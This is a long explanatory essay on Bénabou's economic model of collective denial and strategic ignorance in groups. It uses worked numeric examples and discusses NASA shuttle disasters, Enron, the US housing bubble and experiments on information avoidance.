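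Morale matters for reasons besides free riding. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat hope and anxiety as real parts of well-being that also affect people's health, relationships and use of alcohol or drugs. Moderate optimism can also help people act. They cite a study by Puri and Robinson in which more optimistic Americans worked more, saved more and were more likely to remarry after a divorce. Other studies they cite found that most psychologically healthy people were somewhat overoptimistic, while those who judged more objectively were mainly depressed. These findings don't prove that optimism causes the good results, since people with better prospects have more to be optimistic about, but they do suggest that an organisation that removed every comforting belief could do its members some harm.

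Incentives can sometimes replace shared optimism. If Marta kept 39% of what her own work produced instead of 25%, she would keep working even if she knew the truth, and the group would gain the same 0.08. But the firm would have to measure what each person contributes. A football team or an army unit can't easily do that, so morale is harder to replace there.

A group's optimism can also turn from helpful to harmful without any change in its members. Bénabou observes that a can-do attitude is useful when people are starting a business but dangerous once the organisation takes on ventures with more to lose. Debt has the same effect. Suppose a venture pays back 1 for each unit invested in bad times and 4 in good times. If its owners borrow 20 units at 10% interest for each unit of their own, bad times leave them with 1 + 20 × (1 − 1.1) = −1 per unit of their own money, so colleagues who carry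 on regardless now harm them. Bénabou suggests that shared optimism mostly helped people in hunting, farming and fighting through human history, so they may bring to modern finance a trait that suited safer ventures.

### The curse of Cassandra

In Greek myth, Cassandra accurately foretold disasters, but nobody believed her. Bénabou uses her name for the position of someone who brings a group bad news it has already put out of mind. Suppose Ines, an engineer at Marta's firm who cares less than the others about feeling hopeful, brings up the overheated cells again.

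If the others have already done their work, her news can only make them feel worse. At s = 0.3, believing her would replace hope worth 0.96 with dread worth −1.2, and it would be too late to avoid any of the loss. Each would give up as much as 2.16 months' pay to remain ignorant, so they may refuse to listen or punish her for speaking. If everyone expects this in advance, denial is safer from the start, because nobody is likely to challenge it.

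If Ines speaks before her colleagues start work, they ought to welcome the bad news, because stopping together would spare each of them a total loss of 3.54 months' pay. But a colleague who believed her while the rest carried on would end up at −3.9, slightly worse off than if they had stayed in denial, so she has to persuade nearly everyone at once. Her colleagues may also suspect her motives if she has less to gain from the battery than they do.

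Agreement stops being the obstacle when people care enough about hope. In the third row of the table, s is 1.5, so looking forward to a month's pay is worth more than receiving it. This is a high value, but Bénabou allows for very large ones when the wait is long. After the bad log, each member is worth 0.3 in denial and 0 if everyone faces the fault and stops. Even if Ines could persuade all of them together, they would all prefer that she didn't. The dividing line is

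s* = (m/δ + c − δθ_L) / [qθ_H + (1−q)θ_L]

which is 4.5/3.2, or about 1.41. Between 0.375 and 1.41, denial is the only equilibrium, but everyone would gain by facing the truth together. Above 1.41, nobody wants to face it once the news is bad.

Some real warnings were received as this account predicts. Besides the Enron memo, Bénabou cites the warnings of Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, which the chairman, Alan Greenspan, ignored. But such cases are weak evidence that hope was the reason, because a chairman who had weighed the warnings and sincerely disagreed would look much the same from outside.

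### Protecting dissent in advance

Before the test results arrive, the same sixty people would all vote to protect Ines. With s at 1.5, each would pay up to 1.05 months' pay for an arrangement that guaranteed realism. After the bad log, each would pay up to 0.3 months' pay to get rid of it. Their preferences haven't changed, and they all agree with each other both times. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that people make a plan they will predictably want to abandon when it is time to carry it out.

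Realism leaves these members worse off when the news is bad, so the whole gain of 1.05 comes from the cases in which it is good. If members know that someone would have told them about a fault, they can take silence as proof that there isn't one, which makes a whistle-blower line useful even in years when nobody calls it. The added confidence is worth 1.2 months' pay to each member, and they have a 90% chance of getting it.

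Protection works by making denial less rewarding. Bénabou lists whistle-blower laws, devil's advocates, constitutional rights to free speech and an independent press, which all make bad news more likely to come back in a form people can't ignore. How well these work in practice is a separate question. Suppose the truth about the battery may come out just after everyone has done the work. At s = 0.3, a one-in-five chance of this is enough to end collective denial. Marta's expected payoff would then be −3.94 if she denied the fault along with her colleagues and −3.9 if she accepted it. At s = 1.5, the chance has to be about three in four. So the groups that care most about hope need the strongest protection, and they are also the ones that will later unanimously want to remove it.

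This unanimity makes the promise hard to keep. Ordinary safeguards, such as requiring a two-thirds majority to change a rule, rely on some members objecting, and here nobody objects except perhaps the dissenter. A group that can repeal its protections by common consent will do so exactly when they matter, and if members foresee this, the protections won't discourage denial in the first place. An outsider who doesn't share the group's hopes, such as a court or a newspaper, is therefore a better guardian than a committee of members. By Bénabou's argument, the protection also keeps the group from wasting money and effort on hiding evidence and silencing people.

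A group that needs morale has the opposite problem, since it would gain by agreeing not to listen. But people often disagree about which kind of group they are in, and anyone who wants to silence Ines can say that she is bad for morale. Suppose the firm has to choose one rule without knowing whether a flawed battery would still sell (θ_L = 1) or would ruin everyone (θ_L = −4). With s at 0.3, it would gain 0.08 from shared optimism in the first case and lose 0.57 in the second. It should protect dissent if it thinks the chance of ruin is above about one in eight.

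### Is it right to judge from before the news?

Someone who counts only how people fare in their actual situation could reasonably reject the verdict against denial in the third row. Marta's firm has only one battery. Once the log is bad, nobody at the firm will ever enjoy the confidence they would have had in a sound battery, and each of them is 0.3 better off in denial.

One good reply is that the members would have chosen the protection themselves, knowing how they would feel later, and that a rule only works if it is in place before the news arrives. Another is that they prefer denial only between the news and launch day. By launch day the months of hope are over and each member has lost four months' pay, so they would again wish that someone had made them listen. Bénabou also checks what changes if one starts counting after people have already borne the cost of denying the news, and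 this only removes m from the formula.

However, he counts only the welfare of the group's own members. He leaves out customers whose batteries catch fire and people harmed by an army's high morale, so optimism that passes his test can still be bad overall.

For hope and doubt to cancel out, feelings must also be proportional to expectations. Bénabou notes that people gain from vaguer beliefs if utility is concave in beliefs, meaning that each further rise in hope adds less pleasure, and lose from them if it is convex. He leaves the true shape to experiment. If dread weighed twice as much as hope, nothing would change at Marta's firm, because a group that faces the fault together stops and has no loss left to dread. The extra weight would matter more for someone at risk of Huntington's disease, who can't escape the bad outcome by accepting it, and the argument for comforting beliefs is stronger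 in that case.

Unawareness makes the biggest difference. If people correct for their own forgetting only to the degree χ, good news loses less of its value, and the net value of denial rises by

sδ(1−χ)q(1−q)(θ_H−θ_L) / [q + χ(1−q)]

(The printed footnote omits θ_H−θ_L, which the derivation requires.) For people who make no correction, the expected loss from denial at s = 0.3 shrinks from 0.57 to 0.33. At s = 1.5, a loss of 1.05 becomes a gain of 0.15. These people trust their good news completely and feel no dread after bad news, so they no longer need another source of hope.

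This is the best case for harmful delusion, but it is a narrow one. With s at 1.5, the gain disappears once χ reaches about 0.11, and the experiments on feedback about IQ suggest that people do correct to some extent. When the battery is bad, effort and losses still cost each member four and a half months' pay. The gain therefore consists entirely of pleasure in a false belief, and people who place no value on such pleasure will not count it.

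Unawareness of one's own denial also weakens support for protecting dissent. Bénabou proposes measuring the harm of denial by how much members would pay beforehand to prevent it. Someone who believes she always faces facts would pay nothing to prevent her own denial. She may still vote to protect Ines if she has noticed denial in her colleagues.

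## How denial spreads from leaders to subordinates and through asset markets

In the example so far, every colleague's denial has hurt Marta equally, but in most organisations some people's mistakes matter far more than others'. Marta may lose her job if her manager insists on launching a faulty battery, while he loses little if she wastes a few months working on a faulty one. Bénabou extends his model to include such differences and finds that beliefs then tend to spread down a hierarchy. He also applies the model to markets, where people harm one another through prices.

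### Why subordinates may follow a leader into denial

In the extended model, person i's final payoff is

Σ_j [a_ji e_j + b_ji (1−e_j)]

The sum covers everyone in the group, including i. Person i receives a_ji if person j goes ahead with the project and b_ji if j stops, and both amounts depend on whether the news was good or bad. After bad news, j's denial therefore lowers i's payoff by b_ji − a_ji. If this difference is positive, i becomes more inclined to deny the news when j does, and if it is negative, he becomes less inclined to, which is the MAD principle applied to two people.

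Most of a person's dread comes from whoever can hurt him most, so he is most sensitive to how that person handles bad news.

Proposition 3 covers groups in which everyone depends heavily on the others. Each member has a range of s, the weight on his hopes and fears, in which he would accept bad news among realists and deny it among deniers. This range exists if

(1−q) Σ_j (a_ji after good news − a_ji after bad news) < Σ_j≠i (b_ji − a_ji after bad news)

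If each member's s lies within that member's range, the group can settle into either collective realism or collective denial, even if its members differ in their jobs, costs and temperaments.

Suppose that Marta works for Tomas, who has a generous severance package. Marta's payoffs are the same as before, but the three quarters of them that came from her colleagues now come from Tomas's decision alone. If he goes ahead, she gains three months' pay from a sound battery and loses three from a faulty one. Tomas gains 3.9 months' pay from his own decision if the battery is sound and loses 0.7 if it is faulty. Marta's work adds or subtracts only 0.1 months' pay for him. The condition still holds for Marta, but it fails for Tomas, because its two sides are 0.48 and 0.1 in his case.

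Tomas accepts the bad test log if his s is below 0.30 and denies it if his s is above about 0.33. Between those values, he sometimes denies it. Marta's attitude shifts these limits by less than 0.01, but if her own s is between 0.24 and 0.375, she does whatever he does.

Proposition 4 generalises this example. It holds when there is a range of s in which the worker could either accept or deny bad news, and that range contains the manager's zone of partial denial and both people's values of s. There is then only one equilibrium. If the manager always accepts or always denies bad news, the worker does the same. Her attitude affects his only when both are in partial denial. Bénabou proves that some payoffs meet these conditions, but not that most workplaces do. A worker whose s lies outside her range accepts or denies bad news whoever the manager is.

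The result also holds for many identical workers, if each suffers equally from the manager's mistakes and together they have no more influence on him than Marta did. Bénabou suggests it extends to hierarchies with several levels, and to dictatorships, where people may persuade themselves that a regime they can't escape is not so bad.

Leaders and subordinates can come to share beliefs in other ways. Bénabou mentions a model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already agree with them. Subordinates may also repeat the boss's view without believing it. A change of manager would help separate these explanations. If beliefs spread downwards, existing staff should change their minds, and their private decisions, soon after a realist replaces a denier. If the firm had attracted like-minded people, the mix of beliefs within it should change mainly as staff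 leave and new people arrive.

### Challenger, Columbia and Enron

Bénabou opens his article with the official inquiry into the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003. The board partly blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". He also cites the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Both inquiries describe overconfident managers, but they offer less evidence that subordinates came to share that confidence.

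The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather because the rockets' rubber seals might fail. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it over the engineers' objections. The commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about these objections. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management.

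During Columbia's last flight, engineers knew that foam had hit the wing, and they tried to get pictures of the damage. Managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Some engineers later told the board that they had not pressed harder because they feared ridicule.

The managers' behaviour looks like sincere denial or information avoidance, since they had little to gain from losing a shuttle and its crew. The engineers who kept quiet seem to have been censoring themselves. In both cases, the people who knew the hardware best remained more worried than those above them, whereas under Proposition 4 they would have adopted their managers' optimism. Assuming a low s for the engineers would account for their worry, but the model would then no longer explain why the warnings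 failed. A simpler explanation is that information was lost on its way up, which cannot happen in this model because everyone sees the same signal.

Many Enron employees probably did believe in the firm, as their pension holdings suggest. But in 2006 a jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, its former chief executive, of fraud and insider trading, which means it concluded that he had knowingly deceived people. Ordinary employees had not seen the accounts that worried Sherron Watkins, so they may have trusted leaders who misled them, without denying any bad news they had received. Bénabou replies that fraud and denial often go together, because people who commit fraud tend to be overconfident and to find excuses for what they do. This may be true of Enron's leaders, but it does not show that their denial spread to their subordinates.

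### When investors harm each other through prices

Markets usually discourage people from copying each other's investments. If other developers build more houses, for example, house prices fall and another house becomes a worse investment. Bénabou shows that denial can spread anyway if people already own a lot of what they are investing in.

In his model, investors first acquire K units each and then receive good or bad news about demand. Each can then add up to E more units at a cost of c per unit. At the end, everyone sells at the same price, which falls as total supply rises. Nobody can sell earlier or bet on the price falling.

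Suppose Nadia is one of many housing developers in a region. When bad news arrives, each has nine unfinished houses, already paid for, and can build a tenth for $250,000. In a strong market, houses will sell for $300,000 even if everyone builds ten. In a weak market, they will sell for $150,000 if everyone stops at nine and for $100,000 if everyone builds ten. Good news had a probability of 0.95, Nadia's s is 0.23, and nobody discounts the future. The strain and trouble of denying the news are as bad for her as losing $300,000.

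| Effect on Nadia of denying the bad news | Others accept it and stop | Others deny it and build |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the tenth house | −$100,000 | −$150,000 |
| Cost of denial itself | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| More hopeful feelings | +$379,500 | +$460,000 |
| Total | −$20,500 | +$10,000 |

When other developers build, Nadia loses $50,000 more on her tenth house, which gives her more reason to accept the bad news. But her nine existing houses also fall in value, from $1.35 million to $900,000, and accepting the news means admitting this loss. If she denies it, she can keep thinking she owns about $3 million worth of houses, or $2.9 million if she habitually denies bad news, because she then trusts good news less. The effect of her existing houses is larger here, so she denies the news if the others do and accepts it if they accept it. If everyone denies it, they all build too much and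 the price crashes.

Proposition 7 gives conditions for both outcomes to be possible over some range of s. Good news must have been likely enough beforehand, and the strong-market price when everyone builds, P_H(K+E), must be above c/δ. Existing holdings must also be large compared with new investment:

P_H(K+E)(1+E/K) < [c + m/(δE)]/δ

In Nadia's market, the left side is about $333,000 and the right side is $550,000. (The printed version omits m/(δE), which makes the condition impossible, since the price would have to be above c/δ while more than the price was below it. The missing term follows from Bénabou's formulas for the two limits on s.)

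This correction means that the market can have two outcomes only if denial itself carries a penalty, m. Bénabou requires only that m not be too large, but his formulas also require that it not be too small. If m were zero, every developer with an s above 0.075 would deny the news whatever the others did. Others' denial would make Nadia more inclined to deny it only if her s were above about 0.11, and at that level she would deny it anyway. The market result is therefore more fragile than the result for teams, which holds even when denial carries no penalty.

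Under Bénabou's conditions, investors must have a believable story about why this time is different, and there must be no market price that would quickly prove it wrong. New kinds of assets that are hard to sell fit these conditions. In the second quarter of 2007, only 36% of the assets on Lehman Brothers' balance sheet and 18% of those on Bear Stearns' traded in active markets with readily available prices. The two investment banks valued most of the rest using their own models.

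The model also predicts that people who have already invested more are more likely to carry on after bad news, because they have larger losses to admit. The same can happen to regulators and politicians whose careers would suffer in a crash. They should normally try to calm an overheated market, but if the news would mean that a large loss is already unavoidable, they too have a reason to believe it is false. They may then fail to take steps that could still limit the damage.

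### What insiders believed about American housing

House prices across twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Much of the mortgage lending depended on securitisation, in which banks and other firms pool home loans and sell investors a claim on the repayments. Economists disagree about whether people who worked in securitisation saw the crash coming.

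One explanation is moral hazard, which means taking risks because someone else will bear the losses. In this account, insiders made or packaged loans they knew were bad and sold them to people who knew less. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012), for example, blames a shift in securitisation from the federal mortgage agencies to private firms, which exploited investors' lack of information for short-term gain. Limited liability, which caps an investor's losses but not his gains, can also lead a bank to knowingly keep risky assets if it expects its creditors or the government to cover part of the loss. Insiders may also have made an honest mistake. These explanations predict different uses of insiders' own money and their firms' money.

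| Explanation | What insiders thought | Their own homes | Their firms' holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling known risks to others | A crash was likely | Sell, or avoid buying | Sell the risky assets |
| Limited liability | A crash was a serious danger | Be careful where the loss is their own | Keep risky assets, since others share the loss |
| Honest error | Prices would hold up | Do about as well as outsiders | Keep risky assets if they look profitable |
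| Denial | Prices would hold up, especially if they had more at stake | Buy more than outsiders | Keep risky assets despite warnings |

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested the predictions about homes. They chose 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice-presidents and managing directors, from the 1,760 people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference in early 2006. They used public records to trace the managers' home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010, and compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also benefited from the boom in finance, which helps rule out large bonuses as the reason for any difference. The lawyers matched the managers in age and place of work.

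Between 2004 and 2006, the managers increased their exposure to housing, particularly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. If they had known a crash was coming, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided these purchases. They increased their exposure more than the other groups did, and the difference was larger in southern California, where the boom was stronger, than around New York. Their housing investments as a whole did significantly worse than those of either comparison group. People at firms that sold the securities, or whose shares later did badly, fared particularly poorly.

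Cheng and colleagues also considered whether the managers had simply wanted nicer houses. Managers who wanted nicer houses but expected a crash should have bought cheaper homes relative to their current income, because they would have known their bonuses wouldn't last. Mortgage applications showed little sign of this, although the income data were noisy. The managers were also more likely than the other groups to sell homes in 2007–2009 that they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had overestimated how long their high incomes would last.

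This is good evidence against the idea that most of these managers knew a crash was coming, because they had good reason to protect their own savings, whatever their incentives at work. They could have hedged in ways that property records don't show, but betting against house prices was difficult and expensive. They also weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit histories), so their home purchases reflect their views of housing in general, not of the riskiest loans they handled.

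Telling denial from honest error is harder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who used all the available information correctly might have missed the bubble. An honest mistake that everyone shared would not explain why the managers did worse than people with less information. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in securitisation, or years of success may have made the managers overconfident. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), an early draft of the study, reports that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. If so, some people who knew the housing market well but had less riding on securitisation may have judged the market better. The result is only suggestive, because the draft was preliminary and the published study used lawyers from other fields.

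*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reports that intermediaries' own losses nearly brought down the financial system in late 2008, while some of the biggest winners were hedge-fund managers with little or no experience of mortgages. If intermediaries had passed all the bad loans on to outsiders, the outsiders should have suffered most. Investors also had detailed information about the loans, and analysts understood fairly well how much money the securities would lose if house prices fell. According to Bénabou, who cites this work, the analysts considered such a fall very unlikely even after prices had started falling nationwide.

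Foote and colleagues also question the view that lenders trapped borrowers with low introductory payments. Among people who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12% had a higher one. Selling loans to investors was already common by 1995, when mortgage companies, which worked this way, had nearly 60% of the market.

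These facts count against the simplest story, in which everyone in the industry knew the loans were bad and sold them to somebody else. They are weaker evidence against the limited liability explanation, since a bank that expected a rescue might have kept the same securities. In defence of Credit Slips, private securitisation also grew enormously during the boom, even though the method was old. Foote and colleagues think optimism about house prices caused this growth, but the two could have reinforced each other. If optimism was the main cause, forcing lenders to keep some of the risk would do little good, because lenders who expect prices to rise are happy to keep it.

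None of this evidence tests contagion directly. Bénabou's model predicts that a manager would have been more willing to face facts if her colleagues had stopped buying, but none of these studies varied what her colleagues did. Records of home purchases also can't show whether she dismissed the warning signs or never noticed them.

### How limited liability changes beliefs

Moral hazard can itself lead to denial if people find it easier to risk other people's money after convincing themselves that the risk is small. Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, tested this with 286 participants in Berlin. In each round, investors received €8 and saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds. An investment would earn 75% if most of the dots were red and fail otherwise. Investors estimated the chance of success and decided how much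 to invest. They later judged equally good investments under different rules, using grids with the same numbers of red and blue dots in a different arrangement.

In the basic version, investors bore the whole loss when an investment failed. They put in 29% of their money on average and estimated a 45% chance of success. In another version, they bore only a quarter of the loss, and a participant who had no say in the decision bore the rest. Investors then put in 43% and estimated a 50% chance of success, although the investments were no better. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues calculate that about a third of the increase in investment came from this greater optimism, assuming that the number of red dots affected investment only by changing people's beliefs.

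A third version, which 108 of the participants played, helps explain the optimism. Investors again bore only a quarter of the loss, but nobody else bore the rest. They invested more than in the basic version but less than when another participant bore the rest, and they were no more optimistic than in the basic version. When people knew the exact odds, they instead invested slightly less if a failure would hurt someone else. So concern for others made people more careful when the odds were clear, but it seems to have made them more reckless when they could convince themselves that the odds were better. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues did not expect this result and recommend repeating the experiment.

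Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that investors distorted their beliefs to protect their image of themselves as decent people, and find no sign that anticipatory utility played a part. In Bénabou's model, by contrast, people deny bad news because they dread its effect on themselves. But the experiment gave anticipatory utility little chance to affect beliefs, because participants risked at most €8 in each round and learned the results within two hours, whereas people at a bank may live with their hopes for years. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues think that hope or wishful thinking, not guilt, probably explains why securitisation managers bought so many homes, since those managers were risking their own money. At work, where much of the money belonged to others, both motives could have led the managers to believe that house prices were safe.

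## When members of a group prefer not to know

People can protect a comfortable belief by avoiding the evidence instead of denying it. Bénabou cites research in which far more investors checked their portfolios online on days when the market was up, and in which many people refused HIV tests even when the results were anonymous. He also describes experiments on IQ and attractiveness in which a significant fraction of participants paid to avoid learning their exact score. He therefore built a second version of his model, in which members of a group choose whether to learn the truth. They forget nothing and believe only what the evidence supports, and this version has no separate term for anticipatory utility.

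### Why other people's ignorance makes news more frightening

In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a way to describe people who care when they learn something, even if the timing doesn't affect what they get. Economists call such preferences Kreps–Porteus preferences. The people in Bénabou's second version prefer to learn late.

Suppose an outside laboratory tests Marta's battery and sends the firm a sealed report. Anyone may read it tonight for free, and those who don't will learn the result at the launch. Marta doesn't mind risk in her final payoff, so she values a coin toss between nothing and two months' pay the same as one month's pay for certain. But she dislikes gambling on how her prospects will look tomorrow. They will look better or worse than they do today if she reads the report, and the same if she doesn't.

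In the model, v(x) is the value a group member gets tonight from expecting a payoff of x tomorrow. The function is concave, so a fall in her expected payoff hurts her more than an equal rise pleases her. The more concave v is, the more she prefers to wait until tomorrow to find out.

The report is useful, though. If the battery is faulty, a reader stops working on it, while someone who hasn't read the report carries on and loses f through her own mistake. Marta also loses d, the total damage done by colleagues who carry on because they haven't read it. Let q be the probability that the battery is sound, A_H her payoff if it is, and B_L her payoff if it is faulty and everybody stops. If she reads the report, she will learn that she is getting either A_H or B_L − d. If she doesn't, she will get either A_H or B_L − f − d, but until the launch she faces only the average of the two. She prefers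 not to read it if

v(qA_H + (1−q)(B_L − f − d)) − q·v(A_H) − (1−q)·v(B_L − d) > 0

For example, let v(x) = x − 0.05x² and q = 0.6. A sound battery brings Marta one month's pay, and a faulty one brings her nothing if everyone stops. Her own mistake would cost her 0.2. If the battery is faulty and none of her colleagues read the report, they will cost her four months' pay.

| | Value of reading | Value of not reading | Gain from not reading |
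|---|---|---|---|
| All her colleagues read it | 0.570 | 0.506 | −0.064 |
| None of her colleagues read it | −1.350 | −1.138 | +0.212 |

Marta reads the report only if her colleagues do. Not reading costs her 0.08 on average either way, because it carries a 40% chance of a mistake that costs 0.2. If her colleagues read it, the worst she can learn is that she will get nothing, and avoiding that risk is worth only 0.016 to her. If they don't, she may learn that she is about to lose four months' pay whatever she does, and avoiding the risk of learning this is worth 0.292. In that case, she would give up about 0.19 of a month's pay to keep the report closed.

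If all of Marta's colleagues do equal damage, she stops wanting to read the report once about 40% of them leave it closed. Everyone reading it and nobody reading it are therefore both equilibria, although members gain 0.6 on average in the first and lose 1.08 in the second. Bénabou's Proposition 9 shows that both equilibria exist whenever others' ignorance affects each member strongly enough and each member's own mistake lowers his payoff enough that he would read the report if everyone else did. At Marta's firm, that mistake has to lower a member's payoff by more than about 0.03.

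According to Proposition 10, both outcomes are possible only if the taste for waiting is also neither too weak nor too strong. With these payoffs, the coefficient of x² in v must be between about 0.014 and 0.24. Below that range everyone reads the report, and above it nobody does.

A person who can do more with the news has more reason to face it. If Marta's own mistake lowered her payoff by 0.7 instead of 0.2, she would read the report even if nobody else did. The University of Zurich's *strategic ignorance* describes research by Balietti and colleagues that fits this part of the model. People were more willing to face distressing information when they believed their actions could make a difference. But the research concerned individuals, so it doesn't address whether ignorance spreads.

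Ignorance can also benefit others. In the denial version of the model, the MAD principle makes any benefit self-limiting, but here the size of the benefit matters too. Proposition 8 shows that others' ignorance makes a person less willing to learn when it moves d further away from

d* = −(A_H − B_L) + f(1−q)/q

which is −0.87 at Marta's firm. At that point her colleagues' mistakes bring her 0.87 of a month's pay if the battery is faulty. Good and bad news then mean nearly the same thing for her, so she has little to fear from either. Smaller benefits bring her closer to that point and make her more willing to read. But if the benefit were above about 3.3 months' pay, she would leave the report closed, because the two possible results would again be far apart. (Proposition 8 calls the choices complements for any benefit beyond 0.87, but the first few colleagues to stay ignorant would still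 make her more willing to read.)

As with denial, a manager who prefers not to know can pass on that attitude to staff who depend on him.

Bénabou prefers the denial version for most purposes because its equations are easier to solve and because people in a firm or market often can't avoid the news. Marta, for example, would probably overhear what the report said.

### An experiment with screams

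In *Heads in the Sand*, Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) report what they believe is the first experiment on whether one person's decision to avoid information depends on other people's decisions to do so. The paper is still unpublished, and Woo lists it as his job-market paper. The researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited students at the University of Nottingham. They analysed data from 465 people in 17 sessions, each of which formed one group of about 27.

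A computerised lottery decided whether each group would spend the last four minutes in silence or hearing distressing screams through headphones. Partway through a quiz that paid for correct answers, each person chose whether to learn the lottery's result immediately or just before those four minutes began. If the screams came, their volume ranged from 50 on a scale of 100 if nobody had waited to 100 if everybody had, so each person who waited made them about two points louder for the whole group. Learning the result early cost no money, so anyone who cared only about the noise should have chosen to do so.

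Even so, 29% of participants chose to wait. Most of them felt strongly about it, and the average strength of preference was 6.6 out of 10. Sonderegger and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one by Falk and Zimmermann, in which 52% avoided similar news when no one stood to benefit from their learning it.

To change what participants expected of their group, the researchers told those in some sessions that eight out of ten students in a pilot study had chosen to wait, and told the others that two out of ten had. They also told participants how loud the screams would be if their own group behaved the same way (about 90 in one case and 60 in the other).

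| | Told that few waited | Told that many waited |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the group expected to wait | 37% | 59% |
| Share who chose to wait | 24% | 33% |

The difference in choices was 8.4 percentage points, and it rose to 12.3 when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. They estimate that expecting another 10% of the group to wait made a person about five percentage points more likely to wait.

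### Who follows the others

This average combines people who reacted in opposite ways. After making their first choice, participants filled in a table showing what they would do if 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the others waited. They took the table seriously because the computer would carry out one randomly chosen person's answer.

| Response to others' ignorance | Share of participants |
|---|---|
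| Always learns | 42.4% |
| Always waits | 8.8% |
| Waits if enough others wait (contagion) | 20.6% |
| Waits if few enough others wait (self-limitation) | 19.4% |
| Switches more than once | 8.8% |

Careless answers can't explain the two groups that responded to others. Someone filling in the table at random would switch more than once about 81% of the time and would look like a case of contagion only 8% of the time. Judging by how many people switched repeatedly, random answers probably added less than one percentage point to each group.

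Bénabou's second version does not predict self-limitation here, since others' ignorance was always harmful. Sonderegger and colleagues explain it by changing the shape of v, which they interpret as anticipatory utility. Suppose a person cares mainly about whether his prospects are above or below some acceptable level. If most others learn, the screams won't be very loud, and his prospects look acceptable as long as he doesn't know the result. Bad news could make them unacceptable and good news would add little, so he waits. If most others wait, his prospects already look unacceptable, and he learns the result because only good news could improve them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and someone who minds each extra point of volume more when the screams are already loud would behave the same way.

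The messages about the pilot study changed the first choices of people whose tables showed contagion. Of these people, 24% waited after hearing that few in the pilot had waited, and 43% waited after hearing that many had. The messages made almost no difference to people whose tables showed self-limitation. Sonderegger and colleagues attribute this difference to the points at which people switched. People prone to contagion typically switched when about half of the others waited, and the messages moved their expectations from below that point to above it. People who limited themselves switched, on average, when about 40% of the others waited, and their average expectation was already slightly above that.

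An ordinary group of such people would be in little danger of collective ignorance. If we leave out those who switched more than once, the tables imply that 31% would wait if nobody else did and 32% would wait if everybody else did. More than 40% would learn the result whatever the others did. The danger is greater in a group with many people prone to contagion. In the researchers' simulations, a group of 13 such people could settle on everyone learning or on nobody learning. Replacing about 10% of its members with people who always waited raised the median share who waited in a stable equilibrium from 0% to 22%, and replacing 20% raised it to 100%.

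### Was it dread?

Before choosing, participants rated from −10 to 10 how happy they would feel while thinking about what lay ahead, depending on what they knew. If they had heard that many people waited, they expected to feel worse after learning that the screams were coming, but no different after learning that there would be silence. This fits Bénabou's account, since others' ignorance makes only the bad outcome worse. A simple wish to conform should have made learning less appealing in both cases.

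These ratings, together with people's estimates of the chance of screams, also predicted choices far better than a general questionnaire about wanting to know unpleasant things. When the researchers took them into account, the effect of the message fell from 12 percentage points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. But people gave these ratings moments before choosing and may have adjusted them to justify what they were about to do. Sonderegger and colleagues call this part of their evidence tentative.

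The ratings for waiting fit the model less well. One passage in the paper reports that the message had no effect on them, while another reports that people expected to feel happier about waiting after hearing that many others had waited. The model predicts that they would feel worse, because the screams would be louder whether or not they knew about them. At Marta's firm, her colleagues' ignorance likewise lowers the value of not reading from 0.506 to −1.138. If people did feel better about waiting, they may have been comforted that others had waited too. The message also made people think that screams were more likely, although the lottery was random and did not depend on the pilot study.

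Sonderegger and colleagues offer other evidence against imitation. People who expected others to wait were more likely to wait themselves, but only if they thought screams were likely, and the message didn't change where people switched in the table. However, they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of louder screams from the effect of knowing what others do, because the two always changed together. Fixing the volume would show how much people imitate each other. Another test would lower the volume when others stay ignorant. Bénabou's model predicts that modest reductions would make people more willing to learn, whereas imitation would still make them less willing.

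The size of the effect is uncertain too. If the messages had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of 8.4 percentage points or more about 4.5% of the time. The researchers gave everyone in a session the same message, but their reported statistics don't account for similarities between people in the same session. Even a correlation of 0.01 between those people's choices would raise that 4.5% to about 7%. The effect is larger, about 13 percentage points, when the researchers exclude people who said they preferred screams to silence, or louder screams to quieter ones. But participants answered those questions after receiving the message, so the exclusions could distort the comparison. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that some people's willingness to learn depends on what they expect others to do. A repeat with many more sessions would measure the effect more reliably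 and show whether people outside a student laboratory behave the same way.

### Not wanting to know about harm to others

People also avoid information that would make them feel guilty. Someone who doesn't know that a profitable choice harms a stranger can make that choice and still think well of himself. Bénabou's mechanism doesn't apply here, because other people's ignorance doesn't make his future any worse, but groups may still affect what he chooses to know.

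*Does ignorance love company* (Reher, Götz and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four studies with 760 people. As ignorance became more common, people's views on whether it was socially acceptable changed. In an interactive experiment, participants also copied one another, and selfish people did so more than those who cared about others. This makes it harder to rule out imitation in the scream experiment, where more altruistic people were also less likely to wait. But copying did not change the overall amount of ignorance, which suggests people followed good examples as well as bad ones.

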